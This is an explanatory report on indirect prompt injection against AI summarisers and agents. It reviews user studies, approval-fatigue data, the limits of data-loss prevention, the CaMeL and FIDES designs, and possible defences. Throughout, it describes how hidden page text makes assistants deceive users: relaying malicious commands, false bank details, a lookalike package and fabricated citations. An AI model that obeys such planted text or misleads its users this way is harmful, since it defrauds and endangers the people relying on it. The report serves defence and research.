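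Even with the alert, three in four attacks went unreported, and the alert had an advantage that a real one might lack, because the researchers knew where the attacks were. It helped most where participants could easily check the output. The share who noticed the attack rose from 6.3 per cent with the static notice to 40 per cent with the alert for cover letters, and from 9.8 to 50 per cent for web search. It rose only from 7.9 to 15 per cent for transport and from 9.3 to 15 per cent for email. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking, which agrees with the annotation experiment. But the alert percentages suggest about 20 people per task, so 15 per cent is only three people.

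The study also lacks a false-alarm rate. Every task contained an attack, so the results don't show how often participants would have answered "yes" or "unsure" about an honest agent. An alert may make people more likely to answer "unsure" without making them better at finding attacks. The higher identification rate suggests that the alert did more than make participants unsure, though it may also have told them part of the answer.

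The timing and wording of the question could bias the results. People may forget a small oddity by the end of a session, which would lower the rate, but being asked about anything "unusual" could prompt them to think of something, which would raise it. The sample questionnaire for the cover-letter task also later reveals the manipulation. If participants filled in three such questionnaires in a row, they had good reason to be suspicious by the second.

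### The malicious package and the "expert's paradox"

The software task is closest to the employee's case. The researchers planted a false developer guide in the documents the agent searched. When the participant asked how to add a library, the agent relied on the guide and recommended a malicious package whose name imitated that of a legitimate package. With the static notice, 0.0 per cent of professionals noticed anything wrong, compared with 8.1 per cent of general users.

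Li and colleagues call this the expert's paradox. They argue that experts judge the quality of the agent's output and assume the agent produced it honestly. Professionals also did slightly worse under all three warnings.

The evidence that professionals notice fewer attacks than general users is weak. Under the static notice, professionals noticed 14 of 207 attacks (6.8 per cent) and general users noticed 33 of 342 (9.6 per cent). If the two groups were equally good at noticing, a gap at least this large would still arise about one time in four. Combining the three warnings lowers that to about one in six, but this calculation exaggerates the evidence because it treats each person's three answers as independent.

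The software task alone is even weaker evidence that expertise made a difference. Its percentages are consistent with none of 22 professionals and three of 37 general users noticing the attack. If exactly three people noticed and expertise made no difference, all three would be general users about a quarter of the time.

The labels "professional" and "general user" are also rough. There were 119 professionals, which matches the number of participants who gave their occupation as IT or technical, so a doctor who did the medical task would count as a general user. Li and colleagues also recommended the coding tasks for people with technical jobs or over three years of coding experience, so many of the general users who did them could probably code.

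The results by education are better evidence for the paradox. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6 per cent of attacks and the rest noticed 10.7 per cent, a gap that is harder to put down to chance. But a higher degree is not the same as expertise in the task, and the West Point result suggests the opposite. The safest conclusion is that technical staff did no better than anyone else, which is still a problem for a company that relies on them to review an agent's work.

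### Why participants missed the attacks

From participants' comments, Li and colleagues describe six ways of thinking that led people to miss an attack:

- **Task-focused tunnelling:** people concentrated on the task and had no attention left for security. Only 24 per cent of those who received the static notice confirmed that they had seen it.
- **Partial verification:** they checked the first few results and trusted the rest.
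- **Utility override:** they accepted a risk because the agent saved them so much work.
- **Transparency preference:** they took a warning as a sign of a well-made, safe system.
- **Algorithmic adherence:** they assumed that an agent that performs well must also be secure.
- **Vigilance degradation:** they became less careful as good experiences accumulated.

Partial checks would help an attacker who works through summaries, because most of the summary the employee reads is accurate. If she checks three points against the page and finds them right, she will trust the fourth more, even though it is the only one the attacker wrote.

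Transparency preference is the most surprising of the six, and survey answers support it. Participants who missed the attack often reported more trust in AI systems after the session, particularly those who received the two stronger warnings. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". A warning can therefore leave people worse off if it reassures them without helping them find the problem.

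Li and colleagues also claim that these habits reinforce one another, in a sequence that starts when people find the agent useful and ends when they give up their own judgement. This is plausible, but the researchers observed each person for less than an hour and didn't track anyone through the sequence.

It is unclear whether a company would do better to choose sceptical reviewers. Participants who noticed an attack had started with slightly less trust in AI than those who didn't (3.68 versus 3.96 on a five-point scale), but another analysis in the paper found that people with low and high initial trust noticed attacks at almost the same rate. Trust during the task was a much stronger predictor. Participants who trusted the agent's output little noticed attacks at a rate of 23.2 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent for the rest. But the researchers asked about this trust after the task,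 and people who have just noticed an attack will naturally report less of it.

### Noticing is not the same as refusing

HAT-Lab measured what participants noticed, but an attacker cares about what they do. Most of its tasks did not ask participants to run anything. In the email and flight tasks, the agent did the damage itself, and in others, participants relied on a false score or price. Even for the software task, HAT-Lab reports whether participants noticed the package, but not whether they would have installed it.

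The paper's claim of an "awareness-action gap" has the same problem. Participants rated the attack in the medical task as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed only 7.3 per cent of the attacks there. Li and colleagues conclude that people recognise a dangerous task but don't act any more safely. In the sample questionnaire, however, the severity question comes after a description of the attack, so a high rating does not show that participants saw the danger while they worked.

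*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) is a much smaller study that did record actions. The researchers asked 15 people who were not security professionals to set up a work laptop with a chatbot's help. For the last two of five tasks, they secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or running several antivirus programs at once. Eight participants followed all of the bad advice, four followed some of it and three followed none.

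Participants distrusted the altered chatbot in 17 of the 28 cases that the study classified, but some still did what it said. One followed its firewall instructions despite having "little confidence in their correctness", because they had no experience with firewalls. No participant concluded that someone had tampered with the chatbot.

Participants were less likely to trust the advice when they were familiar with its subject. Only one of six trusted the advice to disable the automatic screen lock, whose purpose most office workers know, while four of six trusted the advice about antivirus software. The employee's case resembles the antivirus task because few office workers can read a system command.

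Lit and colleagues' result probably overstates how often people would comply at work. The instructions told participants to base their settings on the chatbot's advice, the laptop was the researchers' virtual machine, and participants couldn't check anything online. The study also had only 15 people, so the true share who would follow all the advice could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly four fifths. But it does show that people can be suspicious and still comply, so we can't assume that everyone who notices an attack avoids it.

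### How often people approve an agent's requests

Developers of coding agents have much more data on human review, because their products ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. The company launched auto mode on 24 March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and by August the figure was 97 per cent (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic doesn't say whether the two figures cover the same kinds of users and requests, so the rise may not mean that people became less careful.

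A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 999 requests in 1,000 are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 per cent of all requests. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably routine, but points out that users reject 39 per cent of plans and only 3 per cent of individual requests. This suggests that people do engage with proposals they can understand, but it isn't conclusive, because users may reject a safe plan for being clumsy or incomplete.

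Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work with the agent in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

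The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure. About five in six testers approved the command even when they had seen few requests. They may have trusted the agent, misunderstood the command or not read it.

The experiment has two important weaknesses. Anthropic published it to justify replacing these requests with an automated checker, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, so the company stood to benefit if people did poorly. The testers also had none of their own code or data at stake and knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. They might have taken more care on their own computers.

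Even so, the testers' decision is closer to the employee's than anything in HAT-Lab, because they all had to accept or refuse a dangerous command from an AI. The employee has more time to think, since copying a command and pasting it into a system dialog takes more steps than clicking "approve". But the testers worked with commands for a living, and the employee may never have seen one.

### What a reviewer needs to see

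A reviewer can catch an error only if they see something that would look different in an honest case. A manager who approves a payment based on one of Gibney's falsified invoice summaries can't tell it from an honest one unless she opens the email, however careful she is.

Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all read the same account. If two reviewers each catch a quarter of attacks and work from separate evidence, together they would catch about 44 per cent. If both read only a summary that contains no trace of the attack, they will catch none, and adding a third reviewer would only make people more confident in the result.

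Reviewers of agents' actions also often get little information about what they are approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, the least informative form in use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* similarly criticizes requests for showing a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A short, routine-looking command can start a script whose contents the user never sees.

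Most people can't interpret a raw command, even though it is independent of the agent's account. An explanation from the agent would be easier to read, but a compromised agent could write a false one. A useful review needs evidence that people can understand and that doesn't depend on the agent, such as a description of the command's effects from a separate program.

Anthropic designed its automated checker to be independent of the agent it checks. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, so that the agent can't argue for a bad decision, and the outside material the agent has read, where an attacker would plant instructions. When Anthropic left both in, the checker was worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. The test set had only 52 real examples, and the final version missed 17 per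 cent of them.

Without the outside material, the checker sometimes can't distinguish details the agent found in a legitimate source from ones it made up. A human reviewer can also start without the source, then read it after forming a view of the request. The employee could first ask why a request for a summary should end with a command.

People who supervise an agent tend to look where it looks. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, asked 22 people to do eight web tasks alone and eight while supervising a recording of an agent. The websites contained manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. Participants said they noticed no manipulation in 66 per cent of cases when supervising and 59 per cent when working alone. One said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones."

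Yet the supervisors fell for fewer of the tricks. Tang and colleagues write that supervision reduced the problem in 14 of 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a worse result in two. Many supervisors stopped the task when the agent did something they did not expect. The employee could protect herself the same way, by stopping when she sees an unexpected command, without having to work out where it came from.

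Opening the source works well as a check for hidden text, because the visible page or email won't support the summary, but it works poorly when the attacker's words are in plain view. An employee who follows a link to a help page with a false fix will find that the page does recommend the command. People whose computers were infected with infostealers through shared AI chats had read the source. When the malicious instructions are visible, the reviewer needs evidence the attacker doesn't control, such as the software maker's support site or a vendor phone number the company already had on file.

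### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the obligations the Commission proposed to delay. The delay is now law, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the new dates. Rules for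 the uses listed in the Act's Annex III start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation start on 2 August 2028.

Article 14 would probably not cover the employee's summariser, because summarising web pages is not in itself a high-risk use. It would cover many systems that screen job applicants. Euronews lists these as an example of high-risk systems, along with those that mark exams or assess loans. An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, as in one of HAT-Lab's tasks, is attacking the kind of system that the law requires a competent person to oversee.

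A provider could try to meet the duty on automation bias with a notice telling recruiters not to rely too heavily on the ranking. HAT-Lab's static notice was similar, and most people who received it did not confirm that they had seen it. The duty to let overseers interpret the output may be more useful, if providers meet it by showing recruiters which CV passages the ranking depends on. A recruiter who finds that the decisive passage is invisible on the page has good evidence of an attack.

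## Why does output-side data-loss prevention miss it?

People often miss deceptive outputs, so a company might want software to check outputs before anyone reads them. Many companies already use data-loss prevention (DLP) to inspect messages and files, and some now apply it to AI assistants. DLP can stop an assistant from giving confidential data to the wrong people. But the employee's summary contains none, and DLP rules do not test whether advice is true or who wrote it.

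### How DLP works on an AI assistant

A DLP system compares content with rules that the company sets. It can use several kinds of evidence:

- Pattern matching finds text with a known form, such as a payment card number or an access key.
- Document labels record how sensitive a file is, so the system can act on the label without analysing the text.
- Classifiers are models that recognise content with no fixed form, such as source code or a medical report.
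- Destination rules compare the recipient, or the web address in a link, with a list of approved ones.

When a rule matches, the system can block the content, redact the matching part or log the event for later review. In an example from Microsoft, its Purview product blocks a Teams message and offers the sender a link to the reason.

Purview also has rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft's documentation, as it stood in April 2026, lists three:

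| What the rule looks for | What happens if it matches |
|---|---|
| Sensitive information, such as a card or passport number, in the text of a prompt | Copilot does not answer |
| The same kind of information in a prompt | Copilot can answer from the company's own data but does not search the web |
| A sensitivity label on a stored file or an email | Copilot leaves the contents out of its answer, though it may still cite the item |

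These rules have gaps even for confidential data. Purview checks the text a user types but not the files they upload with it, and the label rule does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025. The default policy for Copilot also starts in simulation mode, in which it only logs matches, according to Microsoft.

More importantly for the employee, all three rules apply to what goes into Copilot, and none examines the wording of its answer. This is a sensible way to keep secrets, because Copilot can't reveal the contents of a file it never processed. But it doesn't protect against false advice, because an attacker's email won't carry the company's "Highly Confidential" label.

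### What it does well

Without such rules, Copilot can process every document its user can open. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* points out that an intruder who took over one account could use Copilot to find the company's secrets. A label rule keeps the most sensitive documents out of Copilot's answers, whoever asks.

DLP can also stop some prompt injections. A pattern rule might detect the private Teams messages that Permiso got Copilot to put into a link. But Franklin and colleagues describe traps that make an agent encode private data before sending it, and an encoded card number no longer matches the pattern for card numbers.

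A destination rule is more robust because it doesn't depend on how the attacker disguised the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses one in FIDES, a Microsoft research system that controls what an agent may do. The rule blocks the agent from sending messages that contain untrusted links. A similar rule for pictures would have stopped the reader's browser from contacting the attacker's server in the ChatGPhish test.

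### A payment request, check by check

Suppose the employee works in accounts and asks her assistant to summarise an email that appears to come from a supplier. The email contains a hidden instruction, like the one in the invoice email Barracuda described, and the summary ends with "The supplier's bank details have changed. Please update the payment record today." The company applies every kind of DLP check to the summary before she sees it.

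| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Pass | The employee may read her own email and a summary of it |
| Patterns | Pass | The sentences contain no card number, password or access key |
| Document label | Pass | The email came from outside and has no company label |
| Classifier | Pass | The text resembles routine business correspondence |
| Destination | Pass | The summary goes only to the employee |

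The output therefore triggers no blocking, redaction or logging. Every check has worked as designed, since nobody has learned anything they shouldn't.

Many DLP systems can recognise bank account numbers, so a strict pattern check might block the summary if it included the new account number. It would do so for the wrong reason, because the number belongs to the attacker and the company doesn't need to keep it secret. The same rule would block summaries of genuine invoices that include account numbers, so an accounts department would probably ask for an exemption. The attacker could also avoid the check by leaving the number out and telling the employee to use the form attached to the email.

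The harm comes later, in another system. The employee opens the payment software and changes the supplier's record with her own permissions, and the next payment goes to the attacker, perhaps weeks later. DLP on the payment software wouldn't help much either, because the company loses money rather than data. DLP logs only what matches a rule, so it will have no record connecting the payment to the summary.

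### Confidentiality and integrity

DLP protects confidentiality, which concerns who may learn what, but the attack on the employee breaks integrity, which here concerns what may influence whom. Computer scientists developed separate rules for the two in the 1970s.

The Bell–LaPadula model, developed for the US military, ranks people and documents by secrecy. People may not read documents above their own level, and they may not write to a lower level, because they could pass secrets down. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model ranks people and data by trustworthiness instead, and reverses the rules. People may not read data below their own level, because it could mislead them, and they may not write to a higher level, because they could corrupt the data there.

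An email from a stranger contains none of the company's secrets, so it belongs at the bottom of the Bell–LaPadula ranking. Anyone may read it, and its contents may move up to any other level. The attacker's words can therefore pass from the email to the employee and on to the payment record without breaking a Bell–LaPadula rule. The email is also at the bottom of Biba's ranking, but under Biba's rules its contents must not reach the payment record.

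A milder version of Biba's model lets people read untrusted data but then lowers their trust level to match it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works for an AI agent, which may no longer authorise a consequential action once it has read untrusted text. The same rule would be unworkable for the employee, because opening one outside email would stop her from changing a payment record, and real suppliers who change banks usually announce it by email. A company therefore needs a way to raise the trust level of information after checking it, which researchers call endorsement.

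Costa and colleagues describe the difference between the two properties with sets of people. Suppose that A, B and C may read one document, while B, C and D may read another. A summary of both should go only to people who may read both:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

For integrity, the sets contain the people who could have written each document, and anyone who could have written either could have influenced the summary:

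{A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

As a summary draws on more sources, the group allowed to read it can therefore only shrink, while the group that could have influenced it can only grow. DLP enforces the limits on who may read the summary but doesn't track who could have influenced it. For example, if the employee summarises a public page with a comment section, everyone may read the result, and anyone with an account on the site could have written part of it.

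### Why marking the output helps little

One possible remedy is to mark any output that an outsider could have influenced. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the FIDES work, sets out the usual rule that anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. The rule is cautious because nobody can tell exactly which parts of the input a language model used.

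It also means every summary of an outside page gets the same mark. Suppose an assistant writes a million such summaries and 100 of them are malicious. The chance that an employee's summary is malicious is 1 in 10,000, and seeing the mark doesn't change that, because the honest summaries have it too. Within a few days she will probably stop noticing the mark.

A mark is more useful when an assistant draws on both outside text and the company's own records. If the employee asks for a supplier's bank details, it would help her to know whether the answer came from the supplier database or from an outside email. But the assistant would have to mark each statement separately, because under the usual rule a single outside email makes the whole answer untrusted.

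The mark can also disappear when a person acts on the output. Kolluri and colleagues assume, as most work of this kind does, that the user is trustworthy and attacks come only from the data sources. But the employee might read the false summary, open a new conversation with an agent and tell it to change the supplier's bank details. Her request counts as trusted because she typed it, even though its content came from the attacker. The agent may then make a change it would have refused if the request had come from the email. Narisetty and colleagues note a similar problem, which the programmer Simon Willison raised first. If someone can trick a user into pasting untrusted text, the labels are wrong from the start.

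### What CaMeL and FIDES leave out

CaMeL and FIDES are two of the best-known attempts to make agents safe without recognising malicious text. Both track where data came from and check the agent's actions against fixed rules, so an injection can't cause a forbidden action even if the model follows it. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). According to Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77 per cent of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark while under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded.

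That threat model leaves out the employee's case. Narisetty and colleagues report that the CaMeL paper explicitly does not aim to stop attacks whose payload is text. Their examples are a poisoned document that produces a misleading summary and an injected instruction to the user. They say that controls on actions do "nothing" about these attacks, and that the danger grows as agents write more text that people act on. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, but this concession is credible because they work for LaunchSafe, which builds its own security tools on the same kind of control.

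Costa and colleagues say that FIDES also does not protect against these attacks, which they call "text-to-text". In their example, a planted instruction makes a travel assistant recommend a particular destination. FIDES does not prevent this because the injection neither changes what the agent does nor reveals confidential data. The basic design treats a reply to the user as inconsequential and checks its rules only before the agent uses a tool.

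This choice affects how to read their main result, which is that FIDES with its rules switched on stopped every attack in AgentDojo. The benchmark itself recorded three successes against FIDES. In the travel tasks, it also recorded 11 against a simpler agent with the same rules. Costa and colleagues inspected these cases by hand and reduced both numbers to zero. They had three main reasons for excluding a case:

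- The rules had blocked the action, but the benchmark counted the attempt as a success.
- The rules allowed the action because it did no harm that they were meant to prevent.
- The attack had changed only the text.

The paper does not report how many exclusions fall under each reason. The exclusions are fair for a system meant to control actions, but they mean an attack could deceive the reader and still not count as a success.

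Narisetty and colleagues' own experiment has a similar gap, because it left out AgentDojo's travel tasks, which include the text-only attack that Costa and colleagues describe. They omitted those tasks because their model, a small open one, got stuck in long loops on them. On the remaining tasks, Progent, another system that controls an agent's actions, cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent.

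One of Costa and colleagues' examples shows how an agent can obey every rule and still deliver the attacker's message. A user asks the agent to summarize her three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague. FIDES gives the emails to a separate model that has no tools, and the main model never reads them, so an injection can't redirect the summary to a stranger. The injection can still corrupt the summary, for instance by making it empty. If it inserted false bank details, the agent would send them to the right colleague in a message the user had requested. The rule on untrusted links would not apply to a plain sentence about a bank account.

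Costa and colleagues write that a developer could also apply FIDES's rules to replies, and either tell the user that the text is untrusted or block it. They warn that accepting only trusted text could make the system much less useful. It would block every answer from a tool that summarises outside web pages. In their hotel-booking example, the strict setting leaves a placeholder in the reply where the summary of the reviews should be.

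FIDES can also restrict the separate model to a yes-or-no answer. Such an answer can't contain a command or a phone number, so this works well when an agent only needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting. But the employee wants several sentences, and even a one-word answer can deceive her if she asks whether a payment request is genuine and the attacker gets the model to say "yes".

### Could a filter look for commands, links and phone numbers?

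An output filter could also look for signs of an attack instead of confidential data. CloudSEK recommends that security tools keep a database of typical ClickFix commands, decode disguised ones, and block them or warn the user before the summary appears. Such a filter would probably have caught CloudSEK's own demonstration, which used an encoded command. Similar rules for phone numbers and links might have caught Gemini's false password warning and Copilot's false security alert.

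Such a filter would also flag a lot of genuine help. The employee in the original example was reading about a software fault, and the correct fix may well be a command. Programmers often ask assistants for commands, summaries routinely include links, and a summary of a hotel's website should give its phone number. A narrow rule against encoded commands would cause few false alarms, because there is rarely a legitimate reason to hide what a command does. But attackers could switch to an ordinary-looking command that downloads the rest of the malware.

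The filter would miss requests in plain language, such as "The supplier's bank details have changed" or advice to turn off a security setting, because they contain no command, link or phone number. Gibney's false invoice summaries didn't ask for anything.

A more capable filter could use a language model to judge whether an output asks the reader to do something risky. It would probably flag the payment request, but a genuine notice from a supplier could produce an identical summary. Like a human reviewer who reads only the summary, the filter would have to treat the two alike. If it blocked 90 per cent of false notices with that wording, it would also block 90 per cent of the genuine ones.

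Attackers can also test their attacks against an output filter, as they can against a model. Most of the evidence on how well filters resist attack comes from detectors that look for injections in an agent's input, and an output filter may do better or worse. Narisetty and colleagues describe one detector that scored perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69 per cent of the attacks in another benchmark, and missed all of them after a trivial change. They also cite a study of twelve published defences in which attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey that includes tests of eight defences, similarly finds that filtering text is efficient but gives no robust guarantee against sophisticated attackers.

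### The problem of false alarms

Even a very accurate filter would produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose again that 100 in a million outputs are malicious, and that the filter detects 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. These rates are invented, and probably better than a real filter would achieve.

| | Malicious outputs | Honest outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
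| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. If a security analyst spends five minutes on each alert, checking them all would take about 840 hours, and five attacks would still get through.

The company could show the alerts to users instead. An employee who reads 20 summaries each working day would then see a warning about once a week, but a justified one only about once every two years. She would have dismissed around a hundred false warnings before seeing a real one, which is the same problem as approval fatigue. A filter that blocked the outputs would avoid this problem, but it would also withhold 9,999 legitimate answers.

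For half of the alerts to be real attacks, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent without missing more attacks. That may be possible for a narrow rule, such as one against encoded commands, but it is much harder for a rule that covers every request to change a payment.

The result also depends heavily on how common attacks are. If a criminal campaign raised the number of malicious outputs from 100 to 10,000 in a million, the same filter would produce 9,500 true alerts and 9,900 false ones, so almost half of its alerts would be real. The filter could therefore be valuable during an attack, or on a shared mailbox that receives many fraudulent invoices, even if it is a nuisance in an ordinary week. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of AI summaries that are malicious, so a company can't yet calculate which of these situations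 it is in.

### DLP after the command has run

DLP may still limit the damage after the employee has followed the advice. Some products run on users' computers and can stop a program from copying labelled files to an unknown server or a USB drive. If the command installed malware that searches for company documents, such a product could prevent some of the theft. It could also help against ransomware gangs that steal files before encrypting them, though it would not stop the encryption.

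An infostealer is harder to contain this way, because passwords and browser cookies seldom have a document label, and malware with full control of the computer may be able to switch off the DLP software. An attacker who has the employee's password or cookies can sign in as her from another computer, where the DLP software on her machine has no effect.

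## Which defences can stop it, and at what point?

Developers can remove hidden text before the model receives it, train the model to treat the remaining text as untrusted, and make the summary show the employee where its advice came from. Her employer can limit what her computer will run and require a phone call before anyone changes a supplier's bank details. The employer's controls are more dependable because they can work even when nobody has recognised the attacker's text.

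### Passing on only what a person would see

A summariser can render the page as a browser would, discard whatever a person couldn't read, and give the model the rest. This is the first of CloudSEK's six recommendations, and Barracuda also recommends it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Barracuda often found instructions hidden in page comments, invisibly styled text, encoded data and zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. This filtering removes the comments and invisibly styled text, but zero-width characters need a separate rule, and encoded data gets through if it is in the visible text.

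In Verma and Yadav's experiment, a summariser that dropped transparent text, comments and metadata tags would have stopped all but two of the 63 successful injections. But an attacker who knew about the filter would hide the text somewhere else. Apollo Raines, a software developer quoted in TecnoAndroid's *Phishing, le email nascoste ingannano anche gli assistenti AI*, thinks every vendor should strip hidden content but warns that each new encoding trick creates a new vulnerability.

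Some hidden characters are easy to remove because honest writers almost never use them. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* reports Microsoft's advice to delete the invisible characters used in ASCII smuggling before any filter reads an email. Microsoft found a campaign in which spammers put these characters inside words such as "funding", so that a filter searching for the word would miss it. That campaign made up about 96 per cent of the volume that Microsoft's detection rule flagged. A flag is therefore good evidence that the sender is dishonest, but it only weakly suggests an attack on an AI assistant.

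Stripping hidden text mainly harms people who need text that others can't see. Web developers write labels for screen readers and descriptions of images, and a blind employee may depend on them. If a page's main finding is in a chart, the hidden description may be the only text that states it. But such text isn't always safe to trust. Franklin and colleagues cite Johnson and colleagues (2025), who hijacked web agents that read a page through its accessibility tree, the structured description that browsers provide for assistive software. A reasonable compromise would be to pass hidden text to the model separately, marked as text that wasn't on the screen, and never let a command or payment request from it into the summary.

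Stripping hidden text would also disable some honest uses of hidden instructions. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* describes work at the University of Turin on "integrity probes", hidden text that journals could put in manuscripts to catch reviewers who hand the job to an AI. One probe makes the model refuse the task. Journals would lose this check if every tool removed hidden text, though most users of summarisers would lose nothing.

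Stripping also doesn't remove malicious text that is in plain view, such as a false fix that an attacker posts as a comment under a help article.

### Duplicates, flags and reputations

CloudSEK also recommends giving less weight to repeated passages. Removing duplicates takes little compute, and in the earlier example it cut the attacker's share of the page from 84 per cent to 12. But it leaves one copy, which may be enough for the attack to work if the hidden order to the model also remains.

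The designers of a tool that finds hidden instructions must also decide whether it should alert anyone. CloudSEK suggests flagging invisible text for review. Such alerts are more useful where attacks are more common, and attacks may be common enough in job applications to make them worthwhile. Search Engine Journal cites a study of 196,682 CVs in which roughly 1 per cent contained hidden injections. Suppose a detector caught 95 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other CVs. About half of its alerts would be correct, so a recruiter would have good reason to read them.

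Franklin and colleagues suggest judging the source before the model receives any of its text, for instance with reputation scores based on a site's history of hosting malicious content. This could help against a newly registered site with no history, but it would have done little in many of the cases so far, because the attackers used claude.ai, chatgpt.com or a public-sector email domain, which would all score well. Giving claude.ai a low score would also penalise every legitimate page on it.

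The same paper proposes web standards that would let sites declare which content is meant for AI systems. An attacker could make the same declaration, so these declarations would need some form of verification. Franklin and colleagues also warn that making agents identify themselves could make it easier for a hostile server to send them a different page. A browser extension that summarises the copy of the page already on the employee's screen largely avoids that problem.

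### Training the model to report instructions

Developers can also train the model on pages that contain planted instructions and reward it for not following them. Franklin and colleagues recommend this, along with training on explicit principles of behaviour. The low attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 suggest that a developer can make a model much harder to redirect, although those figures don't separate the effect of training from the effects of Anthropic's other changes.

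A summariser should refuse to obey instructions in outside text, and when it reports them, it should attribute them to their source. "A comment on this page tells readers to run a command" is an accurate summary of a malicious comment. "Run this command to resolve the issue" passes on the same instruction without warning readers that it came from a comment. Attribution would help against visible text, which stripping can't remove, and against a false fix that contains no order to the model.

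The model should also tell the user when it finds instructions aimed at itself, since legitimate pages seldom contain them. Instructions aimed at people are harder to handle because help pages consist mostly of them, and an employee who saw a caution on every one would soon ignore it. The model should save the caution for steps that run code, move money or hand over a password, and for advice unrelated to the rest of the page. CloudSEK's command would have qualified on both grounds, since it would have run code and it appeared in an article about neuromuscular signalling.

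Training a model changes how likely it is to behave well but doesn't guarantee that it will on a particular page. Mynavi News' *Copilotにフィッシング攻撃のリスクが判明、AIがだまされる時代に* (2026), a Japanese report on the Copilot attack, lists patches, restricted access and staff training among the available measures and concludes that none is a complete fix.

### Showing where the advice came from

If a malicious line reaches the summary, the display can still help the employee. CloudSEK suggests an indicator that shows whether an instruction came from a hidden or a visible part of the source. Franklin and colleagues want citations that users can verify. Neither reports testing these ideas with readers.

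A citation is useful only if something other than the model checks it. In one of the HAT-Lab tasks, the compromised agent invented its citations. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* (2026) advises people who get an unexpected recommendation to ask the assistant for an explanation and supporting references. The references may help, because people can open them. The explanation is weaker evidence, because it comes from a model that may still be following the attacker's instructions.

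Commands, phone numbers, web addresses and account numbers have to be exact to work, so they are fairly easy to check independently. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, could search the visible text of the page for each such item in the summary. If an item isn't there, the program could withhold it or mark it "not found on the page". This check would have caught CloudSEK's command and the phone number in Gemini's false password warning, and an attacker couldn't override it with instructions hidden in the page.

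The check works better for summaries than for general questions, because a summary should contain only what is in the source, while an assistant asked how to fix a fault may properly suggest a command it learned in training. The check fails if the attacker's words are visible on the page, because the program will find the command there. The display should then put the command in quotation marks and say who wrote it, so that the employee sees it as "a comment by an unregistered user" rather than her assistant's recommendation.

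A request in plain language is harder to trace. The model may turn "our banking arrangements have been updated" into "the supplier has changed banks", and a simple search won't connect the two. A second language model could compare their meaning, but this would bring back the risk of hidden text influencing that model.

### Live links and pictures

Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti blames ChatGPhish on ChatGPT's trust in links and images from third-party pages, according to Lenta.ru's *Фишинг через ChatGPT. Почему не надо поручать нейросетям пересказать страницу*.

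An assistant can avoid this by never loading pictures from a page it summarises and by showing web addresses as plain text. Blocking pictures stops the automatic contact with the attacker's server and removes the QR code, and the reader loses little. Disabling links is more annoying, because people often want to follow them. A milder version would show the full address and ask for a second click. Neither version blocks a command, a phone number or a request to change a payment.

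The "Summarize with AI" buttons need a different check because the instruction to the assistant is in the link. Help Net Security advises users to hover over such a button to see whether it leads to an AI assistant's address, and to delete any stored memories they didn't mean to create.

### Warnings when someone pastes a command

People are more likely to pay attention to a warning if it is rare. Suppose the employee reads 20 summaries on each of 250 working days and pastes a command into a terminal four times a year. They would see 5,000 warnings a year if every summary carried one, but only four if the warning appeared when they pasted a command. The HAT-Lab results also suggest that warnings help most when the person can easily check the output.

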